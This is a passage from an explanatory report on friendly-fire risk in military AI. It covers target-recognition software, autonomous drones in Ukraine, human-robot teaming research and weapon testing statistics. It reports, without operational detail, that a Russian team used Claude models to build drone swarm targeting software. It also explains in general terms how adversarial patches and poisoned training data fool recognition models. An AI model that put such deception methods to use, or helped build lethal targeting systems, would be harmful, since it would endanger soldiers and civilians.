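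The infrared test may also have been easier than combat. The researchers discarded image pairs that they could not line up, most often because the colour photograph was too dark, and masked areas where they could not label the vehicles reliably. Night scenes and unclear vehicles, where a gunner would most want help, were therefore probably rarer than in real use. But an army can collect far more data than these researchers had, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how any fielded weapon would perform.

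### What changes between the test and the battle

New terrain can mislead a model that has learned the background along with the object. If most enemy tanks in its training pictures stood at the edge of a wood and most friendly ones stood on a gravel training area, trees may raise the score for "enemy". The model would still pass tests that used pictures from the same places, but it would mistake a friendly tank parked under trees for cover for an enemy one.

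A vehicle's appearance varies even more in infrared than in visible light. A tank that has stood overnight can look quite different from the same tank an hour into a march, because an infrared camera records the warmth of the engine. Eker and colleagues point out that a colour photograph doesn't reliably show whether a vehicle has just been running, which is one reason artificial infrared images are hard to get right. Rain cools surfaces and sunshine warms them, and smoke or a burning vehicle can hide part of the scene.

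Soldiers also alter their own tanks by hanging netting and welding cages over turrets to stop drones, and enemy fire knocks parts off. A workshop can change the outline of a whole battalion's tanks in a week, perhaps faster than developers can photograph them and retrain the model. When only a gun barrel shows above a hedge, the software can still produce a label and a confidence score, even though the parts that distinguish a friendly tank from an enemy one may be hidden.

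Recognising a vehicle's type, even perfectly, does not establish who is driving it. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured vehicles from the other. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes a Russian project that illustrates the difficulty. A small freelance team used Anthropic's Claude models to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team trained a classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, divided its targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian systems on a do-not-attack list.

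Such a list protects Russian soldiers only while they use equipment that the enemy does not. If both armies have the same tank, the drones will spare Ukrainian crews when it is on the list and may attack Russian crews when it is not. The software also had a target class called "person", and Anthropic does not explain how the team meant to tell Russians from Ukrainians. Soldiers on both sides often wear coloured tape to show which side they are on, but a coat or mud can cover it.

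Anthropic reports no accuracy figures for the classifier. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but there is no evidence that the swarm flew in combat.

### Deliberate deception

Netting and heat-absorbing covers can hide a vehicle from both people and software. Other tricks exploit the way a model calculates its scores. A computer can generate a pattern, make small changes to it thousands of times and keep each change that lowers the score for "vehicle". Researchers have printed patterns like this, which look to a person like a patch of odd colours but make a detector miss the object behind them. The effect often weakens with distance, at a new angle or against a different model, so an attacker does much better with a copy of the software.

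An enemy can learn how recognition software works through espionage or by salvaging wrecked drones. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It doesn't report that anyone used the kit to design a disguise. Ukrainian experts examined Russian wreckage and learned from an unencrypted onboard computer which kinds of object a drone had been trained to attack. With that knowledge, they could build decoys of those objects or cover the real ones.

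An enemy that hides or disguises its vehicles causes friendly deaths indirectly, because the vehicles get through. The enemy can also copy the tape or painted symbols that the software uses to identify friendly forces, and needs no knowledge of the model to do so. Once commanders discover this, they have to make the software ignore these marks, and their own soldiers lose the protection they gave. A decoy can do more direct harm. If the enemy leaves a dummy tank close to a friendly patrol, a drone that searches for targets on its own may dive at the dummy and hit the patrol.

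An enemy might also be able to corrupt the training data. Developers who collect combat videos from the internet cannot easily tell whether someone has added mislabelled ones. No such attack on a military recognition system appears to be on public record. An enemy would need many videos to change how a large model classifies a common vehicle. A rare vehicle would be easier to target because there are few genuine videos of it.

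### Why jamming moves the choice on board

A small attack drone normally needs one radio link to receive the operator's commands and another to send back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if a drone is ten kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the commands. The command link therefore tends to fail near the target, where the operator needs it most.

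One answer to jamming is to let the operator pick a target while the video is still clear and have software follow it for the rest of the flight. Until recently this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). But if jamming begins before the operator can see any targets, the software has nothing to follow, and the drone must either turn back or search for a target by itself. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming and keeps a human in control, although it can break and limits how far the drone can fly.

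A drone without a communications link receives no updates on friendly positions, so friendly soldiers may have entered the target area since launch without the drone registering it. Nobody can call off the attack either. On the night the USS Gettysburg fired at American jets, someone noticed the mistake and shouted a warning over the radio, but a drone without a link could not receive such a warning.

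*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) points out that attacks made without a link to an operator may leave no operator logs or video for a later review. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) calls it impossible to verify what drones on jammed missions saw or targeted. That is too strong, since a drone can store images on board and some fail to explode. But after an attack behind enemy lines, the enemy gets the wreckage because it holds the ground. After a friendly-fire strike, the drone's own side could probably collect the pieces, but the explosion may have left nothing readable.

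### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published the first public account of drones killing soldiers without an operator, given by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a setting called "Terminator mode", with no radio link and no video sent back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), operators later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

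Kokhanovskyy said of the targeting, "Everything it sees will be killed." Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) similarly describes drones "set to destroy anything in a given area". If that is accurate, they would have attacked a Ukrainian patrol as readily as a Russian one. None of the accounts mentions any way for the drones to recognise friendly troops. Ukrainian soldiers' safety depended entirely on the soldiers staying out of the area and the drones staying inside it. A drone that lost its way could have flown over Ukrainian trenches with the same instructions.

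The story depends on Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only for the final step. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. But he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, where he was unlikely to invent a mission that broke Ukraine's rules. The test probably took place, but its details are uncertain. Without video of the attack, the claim that both dead soldiers were Russian depends on what the later drones filmed and on who was supposed to be there.

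### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city under Ukrainian control. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had chosen its final target without an operator, citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined the wreckage.

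The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises how the attack seems to have happened. The operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Near the end of the flight, its software searched for a type of object it was trained to recognise, reportedly propane tanks. The drone then failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

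The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly good. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and they carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. One computer held pictures of the terrain, which a drone could use to stay on course. However, all the physical evidence came through Ukraine, and the wreckage the newspaper's reporters photographed was from two other drones that had not exploded.

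The three civilians died because they were close to a target that the drone couldn't reach, not because software mistook them for propane tanks. Published accounts don't suggest that the drone could recognise people at all, so it would not have distinguished Russian soldiers from Ukrainian civilians. Russian troops were safe because they were not in the city. If the drone had drifted off course and found similar tanks at a Russian fuel depot, it might have attacked those. Better recognition of friends would not have protected anyone standing beside the tanks unless the software also had instructions not to attack when friends were near.

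Both armies seem to be testing these weapons where few of their own people are at risk. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-held Crimea that select their own targets. Those are sensible places to start, but success there is poor evidence of how the drones would behave over a front line where the two sides are mixed together.

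No public report appears to trace a friendly-fire death to learned recognition software. This is only mildly reassuring, because few weapons have chosen targets with such software, armies seldom publish their own mistakes, and a drone that destroys itself without sending video may leave no evidence of why it attacked.

### Could software recognise friends better than soldiers do?

People perform poorly in some conditions, as the Gulf War gunners and Ramos's platoon showed. Software doesn't get tired or frightened. It can compare a thermal image with a colour one in a fraction of a second, and it applies the same threshold at any hour. A good model could plausibly do better than the West Point cadets did in their practice rounds, at least on clear pictures of aircraft it had been trained on.

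Training data are also improving quickly. Sizov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, reports that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours (57 years) of drone footage from the war in Ukraine to its library for training military models. The footage was filmed in real combat, in varied weather and terrain. The TNO results suggest that it should help, since even artificial images of a new setting raised the scores considerably.

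A model trained on a lot of combat footage may still be poor at recognising friendly forces. Drone crews mostly film the people and vehicles they are hunting, so the footage may show plenty of enemy tanks from above but few friendly ones. Armies can fix this more easily than most gaps in their data because they can photograph their own vehicles from every angle, in any weather and with the latest modifications, which they can hardly do with the enemy's. Allied equipment takes more effort, and soldiers on foot are the hardest case because people in muddy clothing look much alike from the air.

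To settle the matter, researchers would have to give tired soldiers and the software the same battlefield scenes, with friends among them, and count the friends each would have shot and the enemies each would have missed. No published study appears to have done this. For vehicles of known types at long range, the case for the software is strong enough that a gunner would be foolish to ignore its warning that a target may be friendly. The case is much weaker for a drone that hunts people on its own. A soldier who can't tell whose patrol is crossing a field can wait, watch how it moves or ask on the radio, but a drone with no link and ten minutes of battery left can't ask anyone, and it will attack without waiting if its developers set it to do so whenever the score is high enough.

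## What soldiers and machines need in order to work together

A robot could recognise every friendly soldier its camera can see and still shoot one who runs into its line of fire a moment later. Soldiers avoid this largely by anticipating one another's movements. A machine gunner knows where the riflemen are heading and shifts fire before they get there. Tests of recognition software don't measure this skill, and a machine without it can endanger the soldiers around it or get in their way.

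### What people do when they work together

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), an essay that the US Army's research laboratory helped to fund, describes four features of how people work together. They agree, usually without saying so, to pursue a common goal and to warn the others if they have to drop out, which the essay calls the Basic Compact. They can predict one another's actions, and they can redirect one another when conditions change. They also maintain common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions, and repair it when they notice a gap.

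Common ground requires team members to know what the others have noticed, and a shared screen alone does not show this. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a brigade's large display. The commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. Soldiers solve the same problem on the radio by saying "roger" or repeating an order back.

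The ten challenges turn these habits into requirements for machines. A machine should make its status, intentions and next actions obvious, interpret people's signals, accept changes of goal and be easy to coordinate with. It should also warn people when it nears its limits, which is hard to get right. An autopilot can correct for ice on a wing so smoothly that the pilots notice nothing until it can correct no further, and they then take over late and unprepared. An alarm with a fixed threshold rarely solves this, because it sounds too early in some conditions and too late in others.

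Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two basic requirements: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. *Coactive Design* (2010) argues that designers should start from the ways people and machines depend on each other, and use these to guide what the machine does by itself. Some requirements conflict. For example, Klein and colleagues point out that a machine that adapts to its operator may become harder for the operator to predict.

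### A squad crosses a street

In a hypothetical example, a squad has to cross a 20-metre-wide street that runs from west to east. An armed robot at the southern kerb covers a window on the north side, 100 metres further east. The squad plans to cross ten metres west of the robot, behind its gun. Just before they go, the squad leader sees a tripwire on that route and points instead to a gap between parked cars, 50 metres east of the robot. Every soldier sees the gesture, but the robot's software doesn't register it, and its map still shows the crossing point to the west.

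The line from the gun to the window runs diagonally across the street. Fifty metres from the robot, it passes through the middle of the road, where the squad will now cross. A soldier running at four metres a second gets there in two and a half seconds. If an enemy appears at the window at that moment and the robot fires, it may hit the soldier.

A remote gunner might prevent this, but would have little time. A gun camera with a ten-degree field of view covers a strip about nine metres wide at that distance, so the runner would appear on screen only about a second before reaching the line of fire.

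The recognition software may have labelled every soldier correctly. The danger comes from the way the robot and the squad work together:

| Requirement | What goes wrong | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | The robot's software expects the squad to cross behind it | A rehearsed rule, such as no firing along the street while soldiers cross |
| **Visible state and intentions** | Soldiers can't see the stored crossing point or whether the gun is live | A light on the gun, and its field of fire on the squad's handheld maps |
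| **Redirection** | Only the gunner can stop the gun | A stop signal that any soldier can give |
| **Common ground** | The change of plan reaches only the humans | The robot confirms the new route before anyone steps out |

Each remedy has a drawback. If the gun stops firing whenever soldiers are crossing, they have no covering fire if an enemy appears. If the squad waits at the kerb for the robot to confirm, it stays where the enemy may already have seen it. If the operator needs 20 seconds to redraw the route on a tablet, a squad leader under fire will probably move before the new route is ready.

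The robot can also endanger the squad by doing nothing. If its battery dies and it gives no signal, the soldiers will run into the street believing it is covering them. Without the robot, they might have waited or thrown a smoke grenade.

### Why practising with copies goes wrong

Developers want machines to learn such coordination through practice. In reinforcement learning, an agent (software that chooses its own actions) tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. The easiest way to give the agent a partner is to have it practise with a copy of itself, which is called self-play.

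Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistakes only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. The agent chooses an option that will earn both players 8 points if its partner makes the best reply. The human makes the other reply, and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

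Copies that train together can also develop private conventions. Agents playing the card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. Robots that practised street crossings with copies of themselves might learn that a quarter-turn of the turret means "go". They would score perfectly in training, but a soldier would not know what the movement meant.

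Carroll and colleagues tested the problem with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a reward for putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook and serving it in a dish. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some with a varied population of agents, and some with a simple model of human play built from recordings of people playing together. Sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent.

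The agents trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant. The other agents were inflexible. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In another, agents moved as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

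The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. People can do that after a few collisions in a kitchen game, but a soldier may be killed the first time a robot does something unexpected.

### Cooking with strangers

Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners, without prior arrangement, "ad hoc teamwork". *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field back to 2005. Progress on the cooking game has been uneven. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), researchers trained an agent to deal with several conventions and tested it with 25 people. In one kitchen, people scored higher on average with the agent than with an expert human partner. But *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the agents from the 2019 work could stall even in the simplest kitchen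 when a human did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, while others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work after all if one agent had to learn many different kitchens, since it could no longer rely on habits that suited only one. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of training helped agents work with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues then varied the partners as well. They trained six agents in randomly generated kitchens and saved versions from early, middle and late in training, so the partners ranged from clumsy to skilled. A new agent learned to cook with all of them. It also learned to predict how the kitchen would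 look a moment later, which depends partly on the partner's next move.

In the test, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in random order. The new agent earned the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never trained in the two test kitchens, while four of the five other agents had. This is good evidence that agents can learn to work with strangers in unfamiliar places, at least when the task stays the same.

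The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, but Zhang and colleagues found that its internal representation captured a partner's general skill rather than specific intentions. On the street, knowing that a soldier is experienced would not show which gap between the cars the soldier is about to run through.

The cook in the game also has one partner, six possible actions and a full view of the room, and a mistake only wastes some soup, whereas a robot in a squad has several partners, can't see round corners and faces an enemy who may learn and exploit its habits. Even within the game, researchers often rank agents by how well they do with simulated partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check these rankings with people, and describes plans for a 100-person study to do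 so.

Physical robots can rely less on prediction if they act on a signal. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), teams of humanoid robots successfully carried boxes and tables in 92 of 100 trials. Everyone has to start each movement together, because a late lift tilts the load. A human can replace one of the robots or lead the team with spoken commands. Soldiers already act on spoken commands, although gunfire may drown out a shout. The success rate is for all the teams combined, so robots may do better or worse with a human partner.

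### Squad X

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the Squad X programme to give infantry squads autonomous partners. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a trial in California in which Marines moved through desert and mock city blocks. Autonomous ground and air vehicles scouted ahead, watched the flanks and sent their findings to the Marines' handheld devices. A human would take part in any lethal action.

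After trials the year before, the programme's manager, Phil Root, said the machines had let a squad complete a mission that would normally take a platoon, a unit several times as large (DARPA, 2018). This may be true, but he was judging his own programme, and DARPA's 2019 account gives no scores or casualty figures to check his claim against.

Root was more cautious in AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, published as the programme was ending. His team had expected AI to help troops decide faster than their opponents, but found the opposite. Troops with AI planned in more depth, while their opponents decided quickly because they were constantly reacting. Deeper planning is still an advantage, though it probably helps more before a street crossing than during one. Root also said different AI components could contradict one another.

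Another experiment tested whether AI on drones could identify Marines in various camouflage uniforms. Some of the uniforms hid them well. Camouflage that helps Marines hide from an enemy drone could also endanger them near a friendly robot that relies on its camera to avoid hitting them.

### Eighteen soldiers and three armed robots

The US Army's first robotics platoon gives an idea of how many soldiers and how much training these machines require. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes 18 soldiers who operated drones, robot dogs and three armed ground robots. Each armed robot needed an operator and a gunner, and the ground section had nine soldiers, as many as a full rifle squad. The soldiers became proficient with the equipment in a week and mastered it in about two.

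The robots were supposed to move ahead of the infantry and meet the enemy first, but riflemen in the leading platoon often opened fire before the robots could draw the enemy's attention. Soldiers apparently found it easier to learn to operate the robots than to learn to fight alongside them. A robot ahead of the infantry is also between the riflemen and their targets, as is any soldier who goes forward to repair it.

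The benefits could still be large. Young and Winstead report that the platoon's drones destroyed entire enemy platoons in exercises before any soldier had fired a shot. The ground robots drew fire away from soldiers, although they needed work on durability, power and long-range control.

Larger robots also needed more people than planned. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that a cavalry unit tried to run four robotic combat vehicles from two control vehicles but needed three control vehicles. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) gives the ratio as three control vehicles for every two robots. The Army's figure is more likely to be right because it comes from the head of its armour school, in an account of the exercise. The Army eventually wants one soldier to control many robots,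 but in some cases it still needed two soldiers for each robot.

Radio links are another weak point. In Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024), the Army's head of acquisition, Doug Bush, calls the link "foundational to the whole thing" and says he is not surprised by "turbulence" in developing it. Even a fairly reliable link will fail often in a unit with several robots. If each link has a 2 percent chance of failing in any minute, and the failures are independent, the chance that one robot loses contact at least once in ten minutes is

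1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

With four robots, the chance that at least one loses contact is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55 percent

A commander would need a plan for a robot that stops responding in the middle of an attack. Young and Winstead found that a drone could extend a ground robot's range by relaying its signals. But the drone needs its own power and radio frequencies, and without careful planning the platoon's systems can jam one another.

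Soldiers may also decide that a machine isn't worth the trouble. Users of the Squad X systems asked for an interface that they could learn in an hour or less, with every action at most two taps away. Staff Sergeant Andrew Hall, who advised the programme, told DARPA that early feedback would help it avoid building something that troops either didn't use or used improperly. According to DefenseScoop's *The simpler, the better*, the Army reached a similar conclusion about its robot controllers. Janes' *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* reports that the Army was impressed by a map that showed soldiers where the robots were. The vehicles' target recognition worked when they were stationary but was still a problem when they were moving.

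The Army has still kept expanding this work. It planned to field its first human-machine platoon in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested ways for uncrewed systems to help troops breach obstacles (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). That October, the Army created new formations to test autonomous warfare (Federal News Network, 2026, *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare*). The same month, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) described robots at Fort Knox that could also coordinate their attacks. Robots like these could reduce the need for operators, but soldiers nearby would have to anticipate what a whole group of machines will do.

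### Drones beside fighter jets

A fighter pilot can't bring two operators for every drone. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the US Air Force's Skyborg programme, which envisioned cheap autonomous drones as partners for piloted jets. The drones would carry sensors ahead of the jets and take risks that the Air Force would not take with a pilot. The paper's account of Skyborg gives no trial results, so it is not evidence of how well pilots and drones work together.

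A pilot flying with a drone has to know whether it will circle, fly home or carry on with its attack if the link between them fails. A drone that turns back unexpectedly might fly into the path of a missile the pilot has just fired. It could also appear on a ship's radar as an unknown aircraft approaching the fleet, as two Super Hornets did to the crew of the Gettysburg. Giving the drone more autonomy would reduce the pilot's workload, but the pilot might then know less about what it was doing.

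### Training together

The most obvious remedy is practice. Klein and colleagues note that skilled human teams become predictable through long experience together, while organisations with high turnover depend on fixed procedures. Armies often move people between units, so they need both shared experience and fixed procedures. Root suggested certifying a unit and its AI together, instead of testing the software alone. Joint certification would probably have revealed that the riflemen were firing early sooner than a test of the robots would.

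Understanding a machine better doesn't guarantee better results. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites an experiment with a simulated rescue robot in which structured joint learning improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

Root also imagined AI that keeps learning as its unit trains. This could help a robot adapt to its squad's habits, but each squad's robot would behave a little differently. A soldier who joined from another unit might rely on behavior that the new squad's robot had never learned.

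### Adjustable authority

Another approach is to change how much the machine may do without approval as conditions change. Maathuis and Cools model this with a formula for how quickly the machine's authority rises or falls:

change in authority = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

T stands for the human's calibrated trust, S for how well the human and machine share an understanding of the situation, and σ for uncertainty in the environment. The three k values set the weight of each. With the starting values in their example, the result is

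0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18

In Maathuis and Cools's simulation of a team planning a strike, the machine's authority rose at first, and the work went well for about 30 minutes. Then trust collapsed in the uncertain environment, and the machine's authority fell sharply. The simulation had no human participants and depends on numbers that Maathuis and Cools chose, so it can't predict how a real team would behave. But it illustrates the danger that a system designed to hand control back when conditions become difficult may do so just when the human is busiest, like the autopilot that can no longer correct for ice.

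A squad would probably be safer with a simple switch than with software that changed the gun's mode by itself. The leader could put the gun in semi-automatic mode before anyone crossed the street, and a light could show everyone the setting. If the software changed the mode, soldiers could be unsure which one the gun was in. Similar confusion about the mode was part of the problem when a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

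Researchers disagree about whether it is useful to describe such arrangements as levels of automation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs, summarises the dispute. Critics say the levels fix who does what and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the levels show the ways to share control over a task and help researchers measure the effects on workload and performance. The report sides with the defenders. Levels help specify who approves a shot, but the robot on the street could have the wrong crossing point on its map at any level.

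### Treating the machine like a dog

General James Rainey, who led the Army's modernisation command, suggested in Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023) that robots might be like working dogs. Wood (2026) develops this comparison in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Handlers can't see inside a dog's mind, but they learn from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and Wood argues that soldiers could learn to handle opaque AI systems in a similar way.

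Under this proposal, handlers would take part in the system's training and try to trick or break it, to learn its limits first-hand. In the field, they would be responsible for what it did and would have to refuse to use it when the risk was too high. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. The street example shows why this might work, since a handler who had seen the robot miss hand signals in training would know to enter the new route or switch off the gun.

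Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits, because a fault in networked software can affect many machines at once, not just one as with a frightened dog's mistake. Soldiers can also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As one remedy, he suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can move to a new robot, so that losing the old one matters less.

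The proposal is sensible for a robot that already needs two soldiers, but no trials have compared trained handlers with ordinary operators. The proposal also conflicts with the Army's aim of having one soldier control many robots. Identical software would ease that conflict, because a handler who knew one robot would know much about the others. But an update could change all of them at once and leave the handler's instincts out of date, so handlers would need to retrain after any update that affected how the robots moved or fired.

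### The trouble with "teammate"

The US military hopes that intelligent machines will become "trusted partners". Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing systems were still largely tools and "not true teammates". Critics of the word "teammate" worry that it encourages soldiers to expect what a human teammate would offer, such as a warning before the machine fails or an understanding of a change of plan. Even Klein and colleagues, who wanted machines to be team players, wrote in 2004 that no automation that existed or was on the horizon could fully enter into the Basic Compact. They thought future machines might at best join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions literally and missing nuance.

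Wood, by contrast, thinks handlers should treat today's systems as collaborators, even though he accepts that they are not agents in the full sense. His reason is that someone who thinks of an unpredictable machine as a simple tool may be careless with it. This is a fair objection to calling the machine a tool, but the word "handler" already encourages that caution, since dog handlers don't expect their dogs to follow a discussion of the plan.

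Soldiers may come to see a machine as a teammate whatever the manual calls it. Root told AFCEA that Marines and special forces seemed to regard one of the Squad X systems, a network of radios that detected and attacked enemy signals, as a team member. The system used no machine learning. It was apparently enough that they gave it a mission and it adjusted its behaviour to the threat.

No experiment described here tested whether soldiers respond differently to a robot when it is called a teammate rather than equipment. But the West Point cadets relied much more on an adviser when the researchers described it as well tested, so descriptions can affect trust. Designers can require a robot to do what teamwork needs without calling it a teammate. For example, before the squad crosses the street, its members need to know whether the robot has the new route, and a confirmation on their maps would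 tell them.

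## Testing, safeguards and rules

Adding a confirmation to a squad's maps would take little effort. Some of the fixes that came too late for Patriot would have taken little effort too. The Army knew about the system's clock error before the attack on Dhahran, and about its misclassified tracks before the shootdowns of 2003.

### Why the accidents recur

Researchers disagree about why armed forces keep having foreseeable accidents. According to normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the cause is the structure of the technology. Parts of a complex system affect one another in unexpected ways, and if the system is also tightly coupled, a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Complexity is a reason to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who understand the equipment, but tight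 coupling leaves no time to consult, which is a reason for central control. An organisation can't fully do both, so some accidents are bound to happen.

Other researchers point out that some organisations, which they call "high reliability organisations", run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. The US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers are common examples. Their crews study small failures, listen to whoever knows most about a problem, and move authority up or down as the situation requires.

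Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late, when the weapon is already in service. Contractors have traditionally built military software by the "waterfall" method, in which they fix the requirements, design the program, write it and test it, in that order. Soldiers and sailors first try it near the end, when basic changes are expensive. As a result, the screens may be confusing, and faults that users report may go unfixed. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so easy to disturb that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. For Aegis, according to the engineer Matt Jaffe, the Navy's review of the written software requirements ended in a single meeting of a few hours.

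The deadliest of Ding's main cases for American forces involved a ship's navigation system, not a weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had put the navigation system in a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering, and they lost track of who controlled what. Sailors had regularly switched off the system's touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, a preference the developers could have discovered years earlier by asking them.

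Each theory predicts something different about what investigators should find:

| | Normal accidents | High reliability organisations | Late user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical cause** | An interaction nobody foresaw | A mistake that a better-prepared crew would have caught | A foreseeable problem that users had no early chance to raise |
| **Comparison that would support it** | Simpler systems have fewer accidents, whoever runs them | Units with the same equipment have very different records | Systems that users helped design have fewer accidents than similar ones |

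The false track that led to the F/A-18's loss in 2003 fits normal accidents theory fairly well, if interference between radars caused it. The Tornado shootdown fits Ding's argument better. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. That gap in training was also an organisational failure, however. The Gettysburg incident is better evidence for the second theory, since other warships had the same problem with their identification equipment and did not shoot at their own jets.

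Ding goes too far in arguing that a better Army organisation could not have prevented the failure at Dhahran. An organisation that took early warnings seriously might well have ordered crews to restart the system every few hours.

His choice of cases is a more general weakness. If contractors built most older military software by the waterfall method, most accidents will involve software built that way, even if the method is harmless. His one contrasting case is a planning tool that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded it, the developers fixed it within 12 hours with help from its users. This is encouraging, but it was a single 17-day operation, and a fault would probably have delayed or diverted an aircraft, not caused a missile to be fired at one. A convincing test would compare many similar systems, including those that never had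 an accident. Until then, the main reasons to involve users early are that it is cheap and could also help with the problems the other two theories describe.

### Sixty thousand clean trials

Even good developers need some way to check that a weapon is safe before soldiers depend on it. Suppose it wrongly engages a friend in a fraction p of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a wrongful engagement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below some limit, testers look for the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

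(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the illustrative figure used earlier for the 2003 war, testers need about 60,000 clean trials. A shorter test can easily miss the fault:

| Trials, all clean | Highest error rate the test leaves plausible | Chance that a system with an error rate of 1 in 20,000 has a clean run |
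|---|---|---|
| 272 | 1 in 91 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 95% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 | 37% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5% |

The top row has as many trials as the 2013 Mode 5 exercise had sorties. Even if Patriot had shot down no coalition aircraft in the 2003 war, the coalition's 41,000 sorties would have been too few to support the claim. If one trial fails, testers need about 95,000 in total to support the same claim.

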